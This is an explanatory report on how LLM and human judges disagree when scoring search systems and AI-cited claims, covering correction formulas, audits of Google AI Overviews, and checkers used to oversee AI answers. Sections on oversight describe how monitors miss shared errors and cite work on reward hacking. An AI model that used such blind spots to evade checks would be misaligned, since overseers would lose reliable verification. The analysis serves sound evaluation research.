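Rankings of search systems survive disagreement when a judge's error rates are about the same for every system and there are enough topics for chance errors to average out. Both conditions are doubtful for written answers. The overall taus of about 0.8 to 0.85 still justify using a second judge's labels to separate good systems from poor ones, but not to rank close competitors or decide whether a small change improved a system.

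The TREC 2025 support scores suggest that error rates differ between runs. One run scored 0.48 with the assessors and 0.31 higher with GPT-OSS, while another scored 0.46 with the assessors and only 0.05 higher with GPT-OSS. With 17 topics, some of this difference is noise, but noise alone is hard to accept as the explanation for such different gains in two runs that the assessors scored so similarly.

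Error rates can also depend on how good a system is. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied when a system should decline to answer. A convenient rule is to decline when none of the retrieved documents is on the official list of relevant ones. They applied this rule to four search methods and had language models check whether the documents contained the answer. Among the sets of documents judged insufficient under the rule, the share that contained the answer rose from 28% with the weakest method to 72% with the strongest, because better methods find good documents that nobody has labelled.

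Part of that increase is unavoidable, since a strong method leaves few truly insufficient sets to find. But the rule also became worse at distinguishing sufficient sets from insufficient ones. In the earlier model of labelling errors, real gaps between systems shrink by the factor *s* + *c* − 1. The equivalent factor here fell from 0.52 for the weakest method to 0.15 for the strongest. These errors come from missing labels rather than disagreement between people, but they break the same condition. They put the best systems at a disadvantage because the rule counts their correct answers as mistakes.

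The number of topics is easier to check. The definition questions of 2003 to 2005 numbered 50 to 75 a year, whereas the recent studies used 17 to 22 topics. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of topics, so if the 2025 nugget scores vary between topics as much as the 2003 scores did, the difference needed for 95% confidence grows from 0.10 to:

0.10 × √(50 / 22) = 0.15

The best of the 20 runs judged by hand scored 0.39. By this rough standard, it clearly beat only about half of the others, and the next five runs, which scored 0.30 to 0.37, could be in almost any order.

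## What does a reported rate of unsupported citations mean when checkers disagree?

A strict judge and a lenient judge can rank systems in the same order but report very different rates of unsupported citations. Suppose 5% of system P's citations and 10% of system Q's are truly unsupported. The lenient judge flags half of the unsupported citations and 1% of the supported ones. The strict judge flags 90% of the unsupported citations and 15% of the supported ones.

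| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsupported | 5% | 10% |
| Flagged by the lenient judge | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Flagged by the strict judge | 18.8% | 22.5% |

Both judges put P ahead, but the strict judge's rate of unsupported citations for P is more than five times the other judge's. About 14 of the 18.8 percentage points in the strict judge's rate are false alarms. Most citations are good, so a judge that wrongly rejects even a small share of them produces many false alarms. These can make up most of a system's rate, but they hardly affect the ranking because they raise every system's rate by a similar amount.

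### Five judges, one set of answers

Goo and colleagues measured this effect on AI answers to scientific questions. Four open models from the Gemma and Qwen families wrote the answers, on their own and inside OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two published systems that summarise research. Five automated judges decided whether each cited passage supported its sentence.

The unsupported-citation rate ranged from about 3% with the most lenient judge to about 18% with the strictest. Under every judge, the rates for OpenScholar and PaperQA2 were a few points higher than those for the bare models. The paper gives 3% to 18% as the spread on identical answers, but this slightly overstates the spread, because the 3% is for the bare models and the 18% is probably for one of the two systems. On any one set of answers, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest. Three of the judges checked the same 300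 citations and flagged 4.3%, 6.7% and 17.7% of them, and they often flagged different ones.

The researchers tested the judges' accuracy on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people had already compared with passages from papers.

| Judge | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 92% | 50% |
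| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

Goo and colleagues infer that the strict judges' high rates on the AI answers are largely false alarms. That is plausible, but these error rates cannot apply to the AI answers. DeBERTa-NLI's error rate was 75%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 75% of supported claims. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the 300 citations even if all of them were good, but it flagged 17.7%. GPT-4o would have flagged at least 54%, but it flagged 6.7%.

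Only AttrScore-3B has error rates on SciFact that might carry over to the AI citations. It wrongly flagged 6% of supported claims in a larger SciFact sample of 802 pairs and flagged 4.3% of the 300 AI citations, a difference that chance could explain. If its error rates did carry over, almost none of the 300 citations would be truly unsupported.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that AI answers often reuse the wording of the passages they cite, which makes support easier to recognise than in SciFact. Without human labels for the AI answers, we can't tell which of the five rates is closest to the truth.

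The judges differ mainly in how high a score a claim needs before they accept it. They are similarly good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Given one of each from SciFact, AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI each score the supported claim higher 87% to 90% of the time.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the judge. On the 802 pairs, AttrScore-3B caught 48% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6% of supported ones with one prompt. With another, it caught 72% and wrongly flagged 13%. If 10% of a system's citations were unsupported, the reported rate would be 10% with the first prompt and 19% with the second. Goo and colleagues warn that showing a judge only the beginning of each passage also raises the rate, by severalfold.

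### Correcting the rate for known errors

If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can remove their effect. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. The earlier formula for observed precision turned a true score into an observed one. Reversing it for citations gives the true rate:

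true rate = (share flagged − good wrongly flagged) / (bad caught − good wrongly flagged)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of citations, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

true rate = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

Out of 1,000 citations, 93 are bad and the judge catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 good ones, which makes 120 flags. Now suppose that it wrongly flags 10% of the good citations instead:

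true rate = (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 2.9%

The judge has flagged the same citations, but now about 97 of the 120 flags are false alarms. Raising the share of good citations wrongly flagged by five points has cut the estimate by more than two thirds. An error in the share of bad citations caught matters less. If the judge caught only 60% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, the estimate would rise from 9.3% to 12.7%.

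When the error rates do not fit the data at all, the formula can give an impossible answer. With DeBERTa-NLI's error rates on SciFact, its reported rate of 17.7% becomes about −260%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but if the assumed false-alarm rate is only a few points off, the incorrect result looks plausible.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from citations that people have also labelled, and there are usually few such citations. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates as well as the usual sampling error.

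Suppose the judge in the first example checked 1,000 citations, and its error rates were estimated from 100 good and 100 bad citations labelled by people. If we ignore the judge's errors, the 12% has a margin of about two points either way. The corrected estimate is 9.3%, and Lee and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 2% to 15%. Checking a million more citations with the judge would narrow the interval only from about 13 points to 12, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. The false-alarm rate matters most here, so labelling more good citations than bad ones would help. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to find the best split, which in this example is about five good citations for every bad one.

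The interval assumes that the human labels are correct and that people agree or have settled their differences, which is a strong assumption for citation support. At TREC 2024, for example, correcting GPT-4o's 18% rate of "no support" with the NIST assessors' labels would return the assessors' 35%. The person who reviewed a sample of the disputes sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, and would probably have given a lower figure. A corrected rate estimates what particular people would have reported, and other people might report a different rate.

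The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the new answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators estimate the error rates once and reuse them for several systems. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the bad citations from both P and Q, but wrongly flags 5% of P's good citations and 10% of Q's, perhaps because Q paraphrases more.

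| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 12% | 13% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Corrected with P's error rates | 9.3% | 10.7% |

Q's true rate is less than half of P's, but reusing P's error rates makes Q look worse. The correction divides by the share of bad citations caught minus the share of good ones wrongly flagged, so the same mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is weak.

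Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, although the judges marked exam answers as right or wrong and did not check citations. Two language models answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. On these questions, a correction with shared error rates ranked the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

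A newer method, PPI++, avoids reusing error rates. People label a random sample of the system's own citations, and the estimate starts from the rate they find. The evaluator then adjusts that rate using the difference between the percentage of citations the judge flags in the full set and the percentage it flags in the sample. Suppose people find that 9% of 200 citations are unsupported, and the judge flags 11% of those 200 and 12% of the full set. The estimate is 9% plus some fraction of the one-point difference. The evaluator calculates the fraction that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even with weak judges. However, every system needs its own human labels.

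### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries placed above its search results, lacked support in the cited pages. The researchers ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, each stating a single fact, and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited.

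| Grok's label | Share of claims | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a source states the claim | 84.6% | supported |
| Vague: the sources support it only in broader terms | 4.4% | supported |
| Ambiguous: the sources conflict | 1.4% | unsupported |
| Incorrect: a source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | unsupported |
| Omitted: no source mentions it | 7.0% | unsupported |

The rate depends on how the researchers grouped these labels. One claim labeled "vague" was that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 pm, but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony. A stricter evaluator might count that claim as unsupported, and treating all the vague claims that way would raise the rate to 15.4%. Counting the ambiguous claims as supported would lower it to 9.6%. Grok could also find support on any page the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link next to it led to the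 wrong page.

Two people independently relabelled 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label. Their kappa was 0.94, and after settling their differences, they agreed with Grok on 98. They confirmed all 60 verdicts that counted a claim as unsupported, so Grok's flags look reliable. However, they seem to have used the sources Grok had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support on other pages.

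The check is much less informative about unsupported claims that Grok missed. It covered only 20 of the 82,933 "clear" verdicts, and one of those was too generous. The paper's description doesn't establish whether that claim should have been labeled "vague" or was unsupported. If it was vague, the overall rate doesn't change. If it was unsupported, and a twentieth of all "clear" verdicts had the same error, the rate would rise from 11% to about 15%.

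Other errors make the rate too high. The researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, which supplied about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the researchers could save them, which is why only 48% of the claims about climate passed. Xu and colleagues therefore call the 9.6% of claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted" a "conservative ceiling" on real failures. That ceiling accounts only for missing or changed pages, and the true rate could be higher if Grok missed unsupported claims. Grok also left out about a sixth of the facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody checked those.

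The audit is good evidence that a noticeable minority of claims, probably between one in twenty and one in six, lacked support in the cited pages. Those claims may still be true. The searches were also unusual because half were about sport.

### Another audit, with three times the rate

Another 2026 audit of AI Overviews found that a third of the claims were unsupported. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the audit, which Oumi carried out for the New York Times. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and used its own model as the judge.

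| | Xu and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark |
| Text the judge compared | Full text of the cited pages | Only the fragments the citations pointed to |
| Claims per overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with no unsupported claim | 42% | At least 39% |

The two audits' rates of unsupported claims differ threefold, but their rates for whole overviews may be close. The size of a claim could explain part of this. If an overview contains one unsupported detail, splitting the overview into 13 claims gives a rate of 8%, while splitting it into three gives 33%. Checking claims against fragments of pages probably raised Oumi's rate too, because a claim failed even if another part of the page supported it. The audits also used different searches, so the similar results for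 whole overviews may be partly a coincidence.

Oumi checked its judge by hand on 25 overviews, which is only about 75 claims at three per overview. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives, and errors that small would not explain the gap between the audits.

Oumi's comparison of two versions of Google's product is more informative than its overall rate, because both versions were tested with the same judge and the same 158 searches. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the share of overviews that answered correctly but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Part of the increase could come from longer overviews, which have more chances to include an unsupported claim. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives these percentages as shares of correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 searches,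 and the share among correct answers rose from 42% to 60%.

### Audits with human judges

Some audits use people instead of models. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged the sourcing, accuracy and context of more than 3,000 answers about the news. With so many judges, differences in strictness partly cancel out in the overall figures. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because the study covered 14 languages, so different journalists must have judged different countries' answers. A strict newsroom could make a chatbot look worse than it is.

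In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the first results of a benchmark for chatbots. Its staff had asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to the report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they labelled repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, comparing them against benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The report's introduction does not mention a second reading of the labels.

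*A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises the same editorial standards that Full Fact, a charity, applies to public figures. The staff judged chatbots on five qualities: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot cites or attributes good sources. A chatbot could meet that criterion by citing a reputable source that does not contain the claim, so the benchmark's scores do not measure the rate of unsupported citations.

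The benchmark is better suited to finding recurring faults, such as chatbots that presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the questions daily can also show when a chatbot changes its answer, but it does little to establish a general error rate, because the answers still cover only 22 questions. If a chatbot got only one of them wrong every day, its error rate would be 4.5% however many answers Full Fact collected. A different set of 22 questions could easily have given zero or 9%.

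## Can fact checking against retrieved sources be relied on to oversee AI answers?

An operator can check an AI system's answers while people are using it, as well as scoring the system beforehand. A program splits each answer into claims and retrieves evidence for them, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports each claim. The operator can then block or correct unsupported claims, send them to a person, or use the verdicts to train the model. This can remove most of the unsupported claims, but most of the claims it flags may be false alarms, and a second checker tends to miss many of the same unsupported claims as the first.

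### From an answer to a verdict

In 2022, DeepMind presented GopherCite, a language model that backed its answers with quotations from web pages. DeepMind trained it on people's preferences between answers, and it could decline to answer when its best attempt scored too low. A year later, FActScore split AI-written biographies into short facts and checked each against Wikipedia. In 2024, Google DeepMind's SAFE had a language model search the web for each fact, which made it possible to check answers on many more subjects.

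OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a similar process. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the factual claims in an answer. It then takes the claims ten at a time, along with the original question and answer, browses the web, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI used the results to compare models, but an operator could use the same steps to oversee individual answers.

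Checkers can disagree at every step. A claim may lose its meaning when a program extracts it from the answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each could be verified on its own. They discarded about 42% of the claims. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't explain what "this" is. Two checkers who see only that sentence may guess differently.

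The retrieved evidence also depends on the search method. In *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?*, Du (2026) had four small open models judge 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia. Each model saw three documents per claim, and Du changed only the method that chose them. Replacing plain word matching with a neural re-ranker raised one model's accuracy by about 4 points and another's by 2.5, but had no clear effect on the other two. For about 9% of the claims, even the first 200 search results did not contain all the evidence needed.

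A judge who checks claims against the open web must decide which sources to trust and how to treat a claim that no source mentions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which people could label a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The researchers counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate. An operator who treated disputed claims as acceptable would get different verdicts from the same labels.

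Corrections can introduce further errors. When the checker in Goo and colleagues' system rejects a citation, the system looks for another retrieved passage that shares more words with the claim. In one case, a claim about attacks that reveal leaked information cited a passage that only described training on sensitive data, and the system moved the citation to a passage about such attacks. A passage that contradicts a claim shares about as many words with it as one that supports it, so the checker has to approve the new passage. Its mistakes can let a bad correction through. Most of the truly unsupported claims had no support in any retrieved passage, so the system could only mark them for review.

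### One decision per claim

Many of a judge's errors do little to change how systems rank, because they average out over topics or affect all systems about equally. Neither effect helps an operator who has to decide about a single claim, because a correct verdict on one claim does not make up for wrongly blocking another.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

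| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Blocking the claims that the checker flags reduces the share of unsupported claims readers see from 5% to 1.2%. But only 40 of its 135 flags are right, so this also removes more than two supported claims for each unsupported one. Blocking every answer that contains a flagged claim would be worse. If false alarms are independent, an answer with 13 claims, all supported, would have a 75% chance of being blocked.

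A checker that is useful for an error-prone AI system can produce mostly false alarms for a more accurate one, because the share of correct flags falls as unsupported claims become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would raise 107 flags, and only 8 of them would be correct.

In Jain and colleagues' later experiments, people checked about 14 sentences an hour. At that speed, checking the 135 flagged claims by hand would take nearly ten hours, compared with about 71 hours for all 1,000.

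Training is a partial exception, because a model learns from many verdicts and random errors largely cancel out. But consistent errors remain, so if a checker tends to accept claims that reuse a passage's wording, the model may learn to reuse the wording whether or not the passage supports the claim.

### How often people agree on a verdict

People agree fairly well on fact-checking verdicts, but not well enough to treat one person's verdict as the truth. Annotators for FEVER (2018) decided whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it or contained too little information to do either, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.68. Annotators for AVeriTeC (2023) used evidence from the web to judge real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, and they reached a kappa of 0.62.

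People still disagree about many flags at these kappa values. If two people each flagged 5% of claims and their kappa was 0.65, about a third of each person's flags would be missing from the other's list.

Some of these disputes have no single right answer. AmbiFC (2024) kept each annotator's labels instead of merging them. The annotators disagreed more often when a claim left out details or when the evidence made the claim only probable.

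Developers of automated checkers often test them against people. SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Its developers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. OpenAI reports a similar result for the web-connected grader it used to measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers. Human assessors, working independently, agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and an inspection of the disagreements found that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. Both reviews covered only disagreements, so they could not find errors that the people and the checker had both missed.

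Like any raw agreement rate, the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. The grader may still be good enough for comparing models over many claims, which is how OpenAI uses it. On a single claim from the same mix, a person has a one in four chance of disagreeing with it.

OpenAI has continued to use such graders, but neither *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for an August update, nor its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure for their agreement with people in its section on hallucinations. The Astra card also describes a narrower test, which uses conversations in which users had flagged an error and measures whether the new model repeats that error. This should be easier to judge than whether an answer contains any error.

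Seo and colleagues examined how reliable the reference labels in fact-checking benchmarks are. After removing unclear claims, they had 1,749 examples. They ran four language models on these and kept the cases in which at least one model contradicted the human label with reasoning that three automated judges accepted. Two of the researchers then read each of the 344 remaining cases, which took about four minutes per case. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round to weed out slips, they classified the cases as follows:

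| Outcome | Cases | Share of the 344 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

The model was therefore clearly wrong in only a fifth of these disputes. Many of the ambiguous cases depended on what a reader knows or is willing to infer. In one, the reader had to know that "United" and "the Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. In others, the document gave only part of a person's name, or gave 1,000.3 where the claim had 1,000.

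About 16% of the examples have wrong or ambiguous labels. This is probably an underestimate, because nobody rechecked wrong labels that all four models agreed with. On the other hand, the researchers read the model's reasoning before deciding, which may have inclined them to accept it.

The corrections also changed the checkers' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact checking, fell from second to fifth of nine after the researchers fixed wrong labels and removed ambiguous cases. Someone choosing a checker by the original labels might have picked MiniCheck over larger models that did better on the corrected ones.

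### A guarantee on the share caught

Goo and colleagues propose a way to set a checker's threshold so that it catches a chosen share of the unsupported citations. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The checker gives every citation a score, with higher scores for those more likely to be supported. The operator collects *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the operator uses the score at this position as the threshold:

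k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The checker then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same kind of material as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the old scores, so the checker flags the citation.

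The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new citation takes a place in the list too. This correction matters when there are few labels. In Goo and colleagues' tests with 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the formula's threshold caught 92% on average, while a threshold set without the correction caught 85%. With around 200 labels, the difference almost disappeared.

The 90% is an average over the samples that an operator might have drawn. With 99 labelled citations, a particular threshold would usually catch between 83% and 95%. The method also does not limit false alarms, so a checker that assigned scores at random could meet the target by flagging about 90% of all citations.

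Most importantly, the proof assumes that new unsupported citations resemble those used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their calibration set paired answers to questions about research papers with unrelated passages from the same papers. The checker recognised these easily and gave them an average score of 0.20. The researchers then tested thresholds set this way on 71 harder pairs from SciFact, in which the passage is about the right subject but contradicts the claim. These pairs scored 0.50 on average. A threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught only 37%, and one meant to catch 98% caught 61%.

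Recalibrating on the harder pairs restored the 90%, but the checker then flagged about 46% of the citations in real AI answers. With the threshold from the easy pairs, it had flagged only 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2. At the 46% rate, the example with 1,000 claims would produce about 460 flags to find 45 unsupported claims. Goo and colleagues expect real bad citations to fall between the easy and hard sets. They recommend labelling at least 200 citations from the system being checked and warn against relying on the method alone when safety is at stake.

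Disputed labels also weaken the guarantee, because the method treats the human labels as correct. It guarantees catching 90% of the citations that the same people would call unsupported, whether or not those judgments are right. If they wrongly reject good citations, those citations will often have high scores and push the threshold up, causing more false alarms. This could easily happen, since at least a fifth of the examples labelled "not supported" in Seo and colleagues' collection turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous. SciFact had only one ambiguous case among 90 examples, so poor labels are unlikely to explain the drop to 37%.

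If people overlook unsupported citations, the threshold will be too low. Suppose they overlook 10% of them, all convincing enough that the checker passes them too. If the checker catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 81% of all unsupported citations. An operator with labels from two people can calculate a threshold from each set and use the higher one. The guarantee then holds by both people's standards, but the checker flags more citations.

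### Second opinions

If two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, about 4% of those claims (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both, or two out of 50. If they miss the same claims, ten out of 50 will get past both.

Language models tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the models on their own.

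For two checkers with this correlation, the share of unsupported claims that both miss would be:

0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%

The table applies the correlation to the 1,000 claims from before. Each cell gives how many of the 50 unsupported claims are caught and how many of the 950 sound claims are wrongly flagged.

| Rule for two checkers | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 | Identical errors |
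|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either one flags | 48 and 180 | 44 and 133 | 40 and 95 |
| Flag only if both flag | 32 and 10 | 36 and 57 | 40 and 95 |

If two checkers made independent errors, rejecting only the claims that both flag would remove nearly all the false alarms, though it would also catch fewer bad claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, 57 false alarms remain. That correlation was measured on choosing between two responses, so it may well be different for citation checking.

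Some of the correlation may also come from wrong reference labels, because good judges will all appear to err on the same mislabelled example. If each judge disagrees with 8% of the labels, and half of those disagreements are due to wrong labels, the measured correlation would be about 0.48 even if the judges' real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their results for ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels would have little effect on their results.

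Using checkers from different developers may not help much. The average error correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer, though also among models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

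Weaker models' errors are more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong much more often. A vote that included five of them was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the vote of the three leading models alone.

Larger panels can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions about law. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority may also have done worse than the best model because weaker models had equal votes.

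A judge's confidence doesn't guarantee that its verdict is independent of other judges' verdicts either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Jev, the structured-decision model, was confident but disagreed with the reference label. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models matched Jev's. Either these judges make the same mistakes or some of the labels are wrong, and more agreement among models cannot show which.

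### Do people check better with AI-supplied evidence?

If people and AI models make different mistakes, a person is a more promising second opinion on a model's judgment than another model. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They took the most common judgment as its verdict, and the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

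The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority verdict. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did not mislead people.

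When people were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than without help when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. A debate format, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor misled people noticeably.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority verdicts from people who saw the evidence. Some of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice, because this group worked later and could include people from the earlier experiments. In a final round, overall accuracy was 90.3% with practised people who had no AI help. Showing practised people the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

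The most encouraging result for overseeing AI is that unassisted people's errors were only weakly correlated with the AI's. The published accuracies imply a correlation of about 0.10 on the uncertain sentences. This is much lower than the 0.56 between leading models, although the tasks differ and the correlation could be higher on sentences where the AI is confident. Showing people the AI's verdict first would make their errors less independent of the AI's.

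### Which claims should go to a person?

If people review only the claims the AI is unsure about, its confident mistakes go uncorrected. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI was confident about 1,638 sentences, and the published figures imply that it was wrong on about 125 of them. These unreviewed mistakes made up roughly three quarters of the remaining errors even in the best combination.

Having a person review the claims on which several checkers disagree can take a lot of work. The agreement figures that Goo and colleagues published for three checkers imply that the checkers disagreed about 61 of 300 citations. All three flagged the same citation in at most five cases. A person would have to read about a fifth of the citations just to settle the disagreements.

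Disputes between checkers can also be a poor guide to which claims are unsupported. If two checkers have an error correlation of 0.56, they would disagree on about 82 of the 1,000 claims from before, and only seven of those would be unsupported. Another six or seven unsupported claims would pass both checkers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an error shared by every judge creates no disagreement, so a rule based on disagreement cannot detect it.

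People do better at clearing sound claims that the checker wrongly flagged. Suppose one person reviews all 135 flags from the single checker and is right 80% of the time on both sound and unsupported claims. The person confirms 32 of the 40 correct flags and 19 of the 95 false alarms. Review therefore cuts the number of sound claims blocked from 95 to 19, but it leaves 18 unsupported claims in the answers instead of 10, because the reviewer clears eight that the checker had caught. The checker never flagged the other ten, so finding such claims would require someone to read some of the answers it passed.

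## How should an evaluation be designed when assessors disagree?

The best way to use limited human judging depends on what the labels are for. A plan that ranks systems well can give a poor estimate of how many citations fail, and may not help at all in judging a single claim.

| Purpose | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Many topics, and one assessor for all systems' results on a topic | Several labels per item, the right overall strictness |
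| Estimating a rate | A random sample of citations, several assessors, a written rule for borderline cases | The right verdict on every citation |
| Deciding on single claims | Several judges who make different mistakes, and someone to settle disputes | A representative set of topics |

### Ranking systems

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 100 judging slots, each of which buys one assessor's labels for one topic. System P's lead over system Q varies between topics with a variance of 0.04, and the choice of assessor adds a variance of 0.02. With *n* topics and *m* assessors per topic:

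variance of the average lead = 0.04 / n + 0.02 / (n × m)

100 topics judged once: 0.04 / 100 + 0.02 / 100 = 0.0006

50 topics judged twice: 0.04 / 50 + 0.02 / 100 = 0.0010

Both plans collect 100 sets of labels, so assessors add 0.0002 to the variance in each. The second plan has half as many topics, which doubles the variance that topics add. If P's true lead is 0.05, Q scores higher about 2% of the time under the first plan and 6% under the second. The first plan would still be better if assessors disagreed more, as long as new topics cost nothing and each set of labels comes from a different assessor.

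Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two automated judges that accept or reject citations. If each human label is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three makes the better classifier's expected lead 1.32 times as large. Using the same labels to cover three times as many items improves the lead relative to the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The factor from voting never exceeds 1.5, so covering more items is always better in this comparison. The result can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier, for example because the same wording misleads both the assessors and the weaker judge.

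In a 2024 translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had three professional translators rate every item in a large collection. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often all the significant differences in one study pointed the same way in another. Rating *n* documents once consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many twice.

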